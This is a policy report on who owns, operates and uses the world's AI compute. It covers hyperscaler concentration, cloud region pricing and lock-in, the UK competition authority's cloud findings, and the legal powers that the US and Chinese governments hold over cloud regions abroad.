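### Concentration of ownership

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives slightly lower figures, with a rise from about 60% to about two thirds. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries with AI chips in public cloud regions also rose.

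The table divides Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, among their owners. This total is later than the 15 million used in earlier comparisons. The figures for the Microsoft group and for "all others" are what remains after subtracting the rest.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
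| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official sales | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% |
| All others | 3.4 million | 17% |

Google leads because of its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX.

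The Chinese share has been falling, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would raise the share to about 8%.

The "all others" row includes neoclouds and most of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. The term has no exact definition, but Epoch AI describes these as projects that national governments promote and companies generally own. Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Of these, only Singapore is in a region that this investment is meant to reach, and it was already a major data centre location.

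These ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and developments since then could have moved the five companies' share in either direction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Google has probably received most of them. But Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly, and Broadcom planned to deliver about a gigawatt of them in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips, equal to 1.4 million H100s. Nvidia also reported that its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026. The five companies' share could therefore have fallen below 71%, though Anthropic's purchases would only shift ownership among American companies.

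### Who owns the building?

In these estimates, Epoch AI treats the company that appears to control the chips as their owner, even if outside investors own part of the data centre through a joint venture.

Such arrangements are becoming more common because the hyperscalers' spending is outgrowing the cash they generate. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the same five companies' capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In 2026 it is likely to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly use leases, joint ventures and companies set up for a single project, so investors own assets that the hyperscalers use.

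Local companies have an opening, but mostly as landlords. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computer equipment. A local developer who owned the land, building and power supply would have about $14 billion in assets but own none of the chips. Oracle has told investors that it already leases land, buildings and power, and that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on equipment. Its planned Nairobi region, in iXAfrica's data centre, fits this pattern.

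### Why a new region changes one map and not the other

Suppose Microsoft installs 20,000 H100-equivalents in a country that had none. The country's share of the world's AI compute rises from zero to 0.1%. If the chips would otherwise have gone to Virginia, the share located in the United States falls by 0.1 percentage points, and Microsoft owns as much as it would have anyway. If Microsoft bought extra chips for the new region, its share of ownership rises slightly. Ownership does not become less concentrated in either case.

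For that to happen, other companies or governments have to buy chips faster than the hyperscalers do. Cassava's 3,000 GPUs in South Africa are a small example. If the five companies' stock stayed the same, all other owners would need another 2.5 million H100-equivalents to bring the five companies' share back down from 71% to 63%. That would increase the other owners' current stock by over 40%, and it is about 100 times what Microsoft had licences to install in the UAE by late 2025.

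Comparing who owns AI compute with where it is located gives a rough minimum for how much American companies own abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI own about 78% of the world's AI compute, while customs data put 72% of it in the United States. Even if these seven companies owned every AI chip in the United States, they would have 6% of the world total elsewhere. Epoch AI knows of no American hyperscaler that keeps its AI chips in mainland China, so those 6 points would be a third of the 18% located outside the United States and China. The true share is probably higher, because other companies and universities own some of the chips in the United States. But the two estimates use different methods and periods, and an error of a few points in either would change the result a great deal.

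### Ownership and use

The companies that train the best-known AI models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
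| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the best supported because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which Nvidia chips that much power could run, given what Nvidia was selling at the time. It then checked the answer against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses.

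OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX still owns it, but Anthropic decides what to run there.

Customers can also use a developer's model on compute that the developer doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research. If a bank in Johannesburg uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft owns and operates the chips, and OpenAI supplies only the model.

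Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its working chips serve its cloud business, including outside customers such as Anthropic. Google DeepMind uses around 46% of the working chips, some of them through the cloud business. Meta uses roughly half of its AI compute to choose the posts and advertisements its users see.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the time, assuming that chips enter use three months after sale, so the five used about 38%. Smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and makers of image, biology and robotics systems use much of the rest. The rest also includes most local customers of the new regions.

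The share of compute left for other users may shrink. If Anthropic and OpenAI together had 20% of the world's AI compute and that share grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. But both companies have been growing faster than the industry, and they can outbid most customers for chips in any region that suits their work.

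A chip can also be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents AI chips from Oracle in data centres that are reportedly outside China. US export rules still allowed such rentals in early 2026. If chips are counted by location, these belong to the host country, and if they are counted by owner, they belong to an American company. Neither count shows that a Chinese company uses them.

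### A study of 775 projects

Epoch AI's data cover who owns the chips but not who runs the data centres in each country. The best evidence on operators comes from Richardson and colleagues, who looked for data centre projects in every country except the United States.

In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers, sovereign clouds or partnerships with large companies. Where Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no facts from Perplexity's summaries and checked each entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a reported value of $360 billion.

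The wording of the question probably shaped the sample. It made projects that governments had promoted as steps towards digital independence easier to find than commercial cloud regions that nobody had called sovereign.

Richardson and colleagues identified operators by starting with a list of well-known companies and checking what each one did in each project. The list includes Equinix, an American company that mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix can cut off a customer's power, but it can see much less of what runs on those servers than AWS can see of what runs on its own machines. The term "operator" therefore covers companies with different degrees of control.

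The full results are in the version with Richardson and colleagues' appendices. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| – outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic (China's own firms are in the Chinese row) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
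| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the value. Many projects had no published value, so they count toward the number of projects but not toward the total value. American companies probably run larger projects and are also more likely to publish their budgets.

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. That figure adds the American 48% to the Chinese 5%, but about four of those five Chinese percentage points come from projects inside China, where a Chinese operator isn't foreign. If those projects are counted as domestic, foreign companies operate about 49% and domestic ones about 15%. The largest uncertainty is the remaining 36%, worth about $130 billion, which has no known operator. Some of these projects were still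 at the planning stage and may not have had an operator yet.

American companies were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. Huawei, Microsoft and AWS had all opened regions in South Africa by 2020, but it is missing from that list, probably because the comparison weights projects by value and Huawei published no investment figure for its region. The 1% figure for Chinese companies abroad is therefore almost certainly too low.

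Chinese companies seem to have a small presence in AI projects. They had some role, as operator, owner, sponsor or supplier, in projects worth 0.3% of the AI total, while American companies had a role in projects worth 93%. Every AI project for which there is information about the GPUs used American designs.

The 12% of projects with reported setbacks had been delayed or cancelled, or struggled to find customers. Richardson and colleagues trace most of these setbacks to local politics and regulation, or to shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. Among countries with more than ten projects and at least three reported setbacks, Russia had the highest rate at 36%, followed by Malaysia and Pakistan at 30% each. The rate was 21% in Nigeria, 16% in Kenya and 10% in India. Ireland, the Netherlands and France all had rates of 25% or more, so setbacks aren't mainly a problem of poor countries.

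These rates are imprecise, because three setbacks in a country with 11 projects make a rate of 27%. Countries with unreliable grids may also attract few projects, which would keep their failures out of the data. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so projects announced only months earlier, such as Microsoft and G42's Kenyan data centre, had little time to fail.

### Does the United States have a claim over 76% of the world's compute?

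Richardson and colleagues use the American 48% to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over, either because it is in the United States or because an American company operates it. The formula is:

American reach = share in the United States + share abroad × part of the share abroad that American companies operate

The United States' share, 54%, comes from Synergy Research Group. That leaves 46% abroad, so the result is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76%. Replacing 48% with the 56% for AI projects raises it to 80%.

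The two inputs measure different things. Synergy's 54% covers only hyperscale capacity, while the 48% comes from a wider group of projects that includes national supercomputers and government clouds. The 48% also measures dollars, including some that companies had only promised to spend. Much of AWS's $6.2 billion for Malaysia, for example, can't represent compute that existed in 2024, because the commitment runs until 2038. The data are also old by the industry's standards, as the five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 alone exceeded the dataset's $360 billion total.

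The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The middle columns give the two inputs to the formula.

| Assumption | Share in the US | American-operated part of the rest | American reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 54% | 48% | 76% |
| Synergy's share for the third quarter of 2025 | 55% | 48% | 77% |
| Projects with unknown operators divide like the others | 54% | 75% | 89% |
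| All unknown operators are American | 54% | 84% | 93% |
| Half of the American-operated value is never built | 54% | 32% | 69% |
| China has 15% of world capacity | 54% | 34% | 70% |
| AI chips only, located through customs data | 72% | 36% | 82% |

The row on unbuilt projects assumes that all the other projects go ahead, which biases the result against the American companies. The row on China corrects for the missing Chinese projects. It assumes that China has 15% of the world's capacity, with no American operators, and that American companies run half of the remaining 31%, as they do in the sample when domestic Chinese projects are excluded. Combining these two assumptions lowers the result to about 64%.

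The last row comes closest to answering the question for AI. It starts with the 72% of AI compute in the United States, leaves out the 10% in China, and applies the study's 56% for AI projects to the remaining 18%, which adds 10 points.

Epoch AI's ownership data provide a check that doesn't depend on the 775 projects. American companies own at least 78% of the world's AI compute, and in most cases they run the chips themselves or rent them to another American company. If all the compute outside China had an American operator or were in the United States, the share would be 90%. The share for AI compute should therefore be between 78% and 90%. That range includes 82%, and the original 76% looks slightly too low.

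Most of this reach comes from compute inside the United States. In the original estimate, American-operated compute abroad contributes 22 of the 76 points, so an error in the operator data changes the total by much less than the error itself. If the American-operated share of foreign compute were 10 percentage points higher or lower, the total would change by 4.6 points.

The total also combines compute on a country's own soil, over which its government has direct authority, with compute its companies run abroad, over which the government has a weaker claim. If Amazon moved 1% of the world's AI compute from Virginia to São Paulo, the American total would stay at 82%. But Brazil would gain direct authority over the site, and the US government would have only its claim on Amazon.

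## What do local customers and local cloud companies gain or lose?

Most customers of a new cloud region care more about what they can rent there and at what price than about which government has authority over it. Many benefit even if the region has no AI chips, but those who want AI compute still face several obstacles after it opens. Local cloud companies may win business from the region or lose customers to it.

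### From an open region to a rented chip

Suppose a university lab wants eight H100s for a week to adapt a speech model to a local language. It can use the nearest cloud region only if the provider offers an eight-H100 machine there. AWS does in São Paulo and Mumbai but not in Cape Town.

The lab then needs a quota, which is the most a provider lets an account run at once. AWS sets quotas by region and type of machine and counts them in virtual processors. Its eight-H100 machine has 192 virtual processors, so the lab needs a quota of at least that many to run one. New accounts usually start with a quota of zero and have to apply for more. Quotas protect the provider against fraud and unpaid bills, but they favour customers with a payment history over new start-ups.

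A quota allows a customer to rent a machine but doesn't reserve one. If other customers have taken them all, the lab's request fails. Large AI developers avoid this problem by reserving capacity under long contracts. Smaller customers can book a machine for a fixed period and pay in advance, a product AWS calls a Capacity Block. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists São Paulo, Mumbai and Jakarta but no region in Africa or the Gulf. Mumbai is the only place outside the United States where AWS sells blocks of the newer B200s.

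### The price of eight H100s

The table compares hourly prices in 2026 for AWS's eight-H100 machine. On-demand customers can start and stop at any time. Spot customers rent spare machines at a price that moves with supply and demand, and AWS can take them back at short notice. The block prices applied until an update planned for October.

| | Cape Town | São Paulo | Mumbai | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
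| On demand | Not offered | $92.47 | $66.05 | $55.04 |
| Spot, lowest price | Not offered | $78.53 | $23.79 | $16.53 |
| Capacity Block | Not offered | $37.76 | $37.76 | $41.53 |

The on-demand and spot prices come from *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, a listing by DoiT, which helps firms manage their cloud bills. On demand, the instance costs 20% more in Mumbai than in Virginia, and 68% more in São Paulo. A week's use costs about $9,200 in Virginia, $11,100 in Mumbai and $15,500 in São Paulo.

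The price ranking changes for customers who can plan ahead. A week's block costs about $6,300 in São Paulo or Mumbai and $7,000 in Virginia. The Brazilian lab pays less at home than in the United States if it can fix its dates and pay up front, and far more if it can't. AWS charges the same block price in London, Tokyo and Sydney, so the price is weak evidence of local supply. A low price also doesn't guarantee that a block is available on the dates the lab wants.

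Spot prices are better evidence of supply. DoiT lists a spot discount of only 15% on the H100 machine in São Paulo, where one availability zone has it, and 70% in Virginia, where six do, so AWS probably has few idle H100s in Brazil. It seems to have plenty of idle T4s there, because DoiT's *AWS EC2 g4dn.xlarge* lists an 86% spot discount on a small T4 machine in São Paulo.

The lab in Cape Town has to rent abroad, but this is only a small disadvantage for this job because it can book a block in London at $37.76 an hour, and distance doesn't matter while a model trains. Having H100s in the Cape Town region would help mainly if the recordings had to stay in South Africa. For ordinary computing, CloudPrice ranks AWS's Cape Town region 32nd cheapest of 36, with prices about 20% above the cheapest region's.

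Prices also change over time. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, lists AWS's price for a machine with an H100 as $98 an hour. That was an earlier on-demand price for a machine with eight H100s, and it has since fallen by 44%. Block prices, however, have risen. A block in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and 32% more by the summer of 2026.

AWS lists all these prices in dollars. A university with a budget in rand or reais takes on the currency risk, and a bill in local currency doesn't remove it if the provider converts from a dollar price. The Nigerian naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,500 in early 2024, which more than tripled the local cost of anything priced in dollars.

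### When the model runs somewhere else

Customers who only need a finished model can use one through the provider without renting a chip. AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide, lists 151 AWS services in Cape Town, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. But a provider can offer such a service in a region without running the models there.

AWS calls its version of this "cross-region inference". An application in Cape Town sends its text to Bedrock's local address, where AWS checks that the account has permission. AWS then picks a region that is allowed to handle requests for that model and has free capacity. It sends the text there over its own encrypted network, runs the model and returns the answer through Cape Town. The customer's stored files and logs stay in South Africa, but the text leaves the country, along with any patient records or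 bank details in it.

The largest models offered in Cape Town probably run elsewhere, since they are far too big for the chips that AWS rents to customers there. AWS could be keeping better chips in the region for its own services, but customers can't easily check this.

Routing gives South African users access to a model that local chips couldn't run, and it lets the provider use idle machines in one region to meet peak demand in another. The extra delay is small compared with the time the model takes to generate its answer.

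The promise of local AI is much weaker, though. A local address satisfies a rule that data must be stored in the country, but not a rule that it must also be processed there. The South African government can't inspect the chips that process the requests, and a cable failure can cut off the service while the local data centre runs normally. Routing requests abroad also gives the provider less reason to install AI chips in Cape Town. Settings that restrict where requests run are useful only if the permitted locations have suitable chips.

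### How customers become locked in

A customer is locked in when switching providers would cost more than it would save. Suppose a hospital group keeps 200 terabytes of scans in a hyperscaler's local region, and a local company offers the group H100s for 20% less than the hyperscaler charges.

The hospital first has to copy its scans to the local company, and providers charge an egress fee for data that leave their cloud. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, the fee is $20,000. If the hyperscaler charges Mumbai's on-demand price, the local offer saves $13.21 an hour, so the hospital recovers the fee after running the machine nonstop for 63 days. It pays another egress fee whenever it sends new scans.

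Discounts for committed spending are a second obstacle. Suppose the hospital has promised to spend $1 million a year with the hyperscaler and is on course to spend exactly that. If it moves $200,000 of work to the local company, it still owes the hyperscaler the full million, so until the contract ends, anything it pays the local company is an extra cost, however low the price.

Commitments to a single type of machine have a similar effect. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists a 21% discount on the H100 machine for customers in Virginia who make a one-year commitment they can use on any machine, and a 37% discount if they commit to that machine's family. The second option costs $34.68 an hour all year, whether or not the machine is used. It is cheaper than on-demand rental only if the machine runs more than 63% of the time, so customers who have signed up have good reason to keep their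 work there.

Proprietary services are often the hardest to leave. The hospital's software may depend on the hyperscaler's own database, access controls and AI tools, and its engineers would have to rewrite those parts for another cloud. The chips can be proprietary too. AWS rents its Trainium2 in São Paulo at $2.24 an hour, the same price as in Ohio. If one and a half Trainium2s equal one H100, that is about $3.35 an hour per H100-equivalent, 29% less than an H100 in a Capacity Block. But a developer who tunes software for Trainium would have to do more work to move it to a local provider's Nvidia chips.

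### What the British competition authority found

The most detailed public evidence on lock-in comes from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Google, in third place, had 5–10% of the market.

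The CMA found that egress fees and technical barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. It did not find that committed-spending discounts harm competition, because rivals can profitably compete against them. A small company in Nairobi or Lima that sells GPUs but few other services may not be able to, since it has less to offer a customer whose contract is up for renewal. The CMA also cleared cloud credits, the free allowances that providers give to start-ups and others, but warned that they could become harmful if they grew.

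It also objected to Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft charges AWS and Google more for some products than it charges some of its own cloud customers, which makes its rivals' clouds more expensive for anyone who depends on that software.

AI had not yet changed competition much. Few customers chose a cloud for its AI services, and the users of rented AI chips were mostly a small number of model developers. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

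The CMA's investigators recommended formal inquiries that could have led to binding rules for Microsoft and AWS. In March 2026 its board instead accepted voluntary steps, set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a UK customer switches even one service, lower the fees for customers who use two clouds at once, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

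*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres, starting with Google's. The CMA now wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move whole systems more easily. In November it began collecting evidence on both (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation. Separately, it is due to decide by 13 February 2027 whether Microsoft's business software should come under its strictest rules. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and work with other companies' products.

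Customers in Brazil, India and South Africa get only part of this. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Microsoft says it has abolished egress fees worldwide for customers who switch clouds. Microsoft offers its wider terms only in the UK. The worldwide waiver wouldn't help the hospital group in the example, which wants to keep its scans where they are and rent GPUs from someone else. Better terms for such customers depend on their own competition authorities or on the companies' goodwill. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft promises to share information about the UK changes with regulators elsewhere.

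Lock-in may be worse in countries with new regions than in Britain. If only one hyperscaler has a region there and data residency rules forbid moving data abroad, a customer can leave only for a local provider, which may lack half of the services the customer uses. But many firms in these countries haven't moved to the cloud yet, so they can still write software that runs on several clouds, which costs far less than converting it later.

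### Do the regions help or displace local companies?

Supporters of the regions argue that local companies build on them. A start-up can rent a database and a few processors for a small monthly sum instead of buying servers. Software firms can sell products that run on the hyperscaler's cloud, consultants can help banks move to it, and data centre companies such as iXAfrica can rent space to the hyperscaler. Some investments come with training. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) mentions Microsoft's engineering and research centres in Africa as examples. The institute, a London think tank, has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle.

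Many of a new region's first customers were probably already buying cloud services from abroad, so the region takes their business from data centers in Virginia or Ireland more than from local companies. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports, and that Brazil and Mexico buy a third of US cloud exports to developing countries. These statistics miss a great deal, however, since the $8.3 billion of American cloud exports they record for 2023 equals only 4% of the three largest providers' revenue.

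The opposing argument is that scale favors larger providers. The CMA found that they have lower average costs and that customers value a wide range of services, both of which make it hard for new companies to enter. A local company that was the only cloud provider in its country also loses that advantage when a hyperscaler opens a region there.

Government contracts matter especially because the state is often the largest potential customer in a small market. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reports that even in Britain, smaller providers complained to the CMA that the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior officials. If Kenya had committed to buying capacity from Microsoft and G42, it would have had less to spend with Kenyan providers.

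Europe's experience supports the pessimists to some extent. American companies have run cloud regions there for well over a decade, and OVHcloud, Europe's largest public cloud company, had about $1 billion in revenue in 2024, roughly 1% of AWS's. In China, where foreign providers face tight restrictions, domestic companies dominate. But China also has a huge home market, and OVHcloud might have stayed small even without American cloud regions in Europe. A good test would compare local providers' revenue before and after a hyperscaler arrived, in many countries of different sizes.

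Both effects can occur at once in different parts of the industry. Companies that write software or run applications get cheaper computing, while companies that rent out servers face a much larger competitor.

Governments can direct some demand to local providers by subsidising customers. South Korea has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for local cloud platforms. That sum would pay for about 25 days on an eight-H100 machine at AWS's on-demand price in Virginia, or 15 days at the São Paulo price, which is enough to adapt a model but not to train a large one. The World Bank warns that such schemes are costly to expand, tend to benefit established start-ups and prestigious universities, and do not ease the chip shortage.

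### Jobs, tax and adoption

The best-known job figures come from Virginia. The World Bank's chapter reports that data centres there created nearly 15,000 direct jobs in 2018, more than 45,000 including indirect effects, and $600 million in state and local taxes. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, a trade association, published these figures. Two thirds of the total are estimates of jobs that suppliers and employees' spending support elsewhere in the economy, so the total depends heavily on the model used to calculate them.

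Northern Virginia also has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, with around 200. A country with one cloud region can't expect the same clusters of specialist builders and engineers. The Tony Blair Institute, which favours AI investment, acknowledges that data centres run with minimal staff. Construction employs more people, but only for a few years, and most of the capital spending goes on imported chips and computers.

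Tax revenue depends on what the government gives away to attract the project. Virginia's $600 million is a gross figure, before subtracting tax breaks and the cost of extra power lines and roads. The World Bank cites research suggesting that tax exemptions for data centres can affect electricity prices and crowd out industries that employ more people. It also gives a favourable example, the Chinese province of Guizhou, whose digital economy grew faster than any other province's for seven years after it became a data storage centre. Guizhou started from a low base and had strong government backing, so the data centres may explain only part of this growth.

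For most countries, the larger gain would come from using AI in hospitals, farms, banks and government offices. The Tony Blair Institute argues that a data centre creates value mainly where people use its applications, and that a host country without its own AI industry could supply the power and water while the returns go elsewhere. It recommends that governments reserve part of each site's capacity for local start-ups and researchers.

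Most AI services work well from another continent, so customers don't need a local region to adopt them. The World Bank lists other obstacles to adoption, including unreliable power and internet connections, a shortage of engineers and outdated procurement rules that keep public agencies off the cloud. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Kenya and Nigeria, bought only 2% of American cloud exports in 2023. A new region lets a bank use the cloud if it is barred from sending its records abroad, but it doesn't help a clinic that lacks a reliable internet connection.

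## What power do the companies' home governments keep over regions abroad?

A home government can influence a cloud region abroad by giving orders to the company that runs it or by controlling the supply of chips. Orders work because the company's managers and many of its assets are in its home country. Chip controls also apply to data centres that local companies own and run. The US government has both powers. The Chinese government has authority over Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, but it can't withhold the chips that most regions use, because American companies design them.

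### Authority over the company

Under international law, a state may regulate its companies' conduct abroad, but it may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

Brazilian police can enter AWS's buildings in São Paulo with a Brazilian court order. American officials can't enter them, but they can fine Amazon or prosecute its managers in the United States. They may not need anyone in Brazil to act, because a hyperscaler can suspend an account or copy a file remotely.

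Hyperscalers often run a region through a subsidiary that is registered in the host country and is legally a local company. Most US sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches but not these subsidiaries. The main exceptions are the programmes on Cuba and Iran. However, the parent company is still bound, and the subsidiary can't run for long without the parent's software and engineers.

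The estimate that American authority extends to 76% of the world's compute adds up claims of this kind. It doesn't measure how often the government acts on them or what it can make a company do.

### What the CLOUD Act compels

In 2013, American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't apply to data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

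The act requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Storing data in a local region therefore does not exempt a provider that can access them. The act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the country.

Investigators still normally need a warrant to read the contents of a customer's files, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime. In 2008, Congress gave intelligence agencies a separate, broader power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to direct American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

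A provider can ask the court to cancel or change a CLOUD Act demand within 14 days if it reasonably believes two things:

- the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

A government qualifies only if it has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States that meets the act's conditions. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first two to sign one. In other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh a conflict with foreign law but don't have to defer to that law.

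Suppose prosecutors in New York are investigating a Brazilian hospital's supplier for fraud and get a warrant for the hospital's files, which AWS stores in São Paulo. AWS could argue that handing them over would break Brazil's data protection law. The judge would consider how important the files are, whether prosecutors could get them through a treaty request to Brazil, and how strong each country's interest is. If the judge still ordered disclosure, AWS would have to break either American or Brazilian law.

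The act doesn't require providers to decrypt data. If the hospital encrypts its scans and keeps the keys itself, AWS can hand over only unreadable files. This protection works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process the data in readable form. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American exporters offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing.

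The CLOUD Act covers only data, so the US government couldn't use it to shut down a region or reassign its chips. To stop a service, it would more likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, the president can forbid Americans to deal with particular people, companies or entire countries. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In June 2024 the Treasury used this power to bar Americans from supplying Russia with cloud services for certain business and design software.

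### The Chinese equivalents

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The same law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval.

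Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend abroad. In 2018 Huawei gave the US telecoms regulator a legal opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not empower the government to make Huawei plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether a company could refuse the Communist Party and win in court. His argument is more convincing for a cloud region. Neither law gives providers a procedure for objecting that a demand conflicts with foreign law, and no large Chinese cloud company is publicly known to have defeated such a demand in court.

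There is little public evidence of home governments actually using these powers. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that servers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building. China called the report absurd, and African Union leaders also denied it. Even if the report is right, it concerned an office network, so it shows little about how the Chinese government would treat a commercial cloud region.

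### Three interruptions

Three disputes in 2025 show what can happen when a cloud company stops serving a customer abroad. All three involved Microsoft.

| Customer | Basis for the interruption | Did a government order it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | US sanctions | It banned services to him, but no order to close the account is public | He moved to another email provider |
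| Nayara Energy, India | EU sanctions | The EU sanctioned the company; Microsoft decided to suspend it | Service returned after about eight days |
| An Israeli military unit | Microsoft's terms of service | No | The unit lost some storage and AI services |

President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, after it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and the US government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

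These versions of events are compatible, since Khan could have lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. They do not show whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. Either way, the decision followed from American law, even though the court sits in the Netherlands and Khan is British.

Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later the company lost access to its Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, that Nayara had paid for its licences, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July and said only that it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running.

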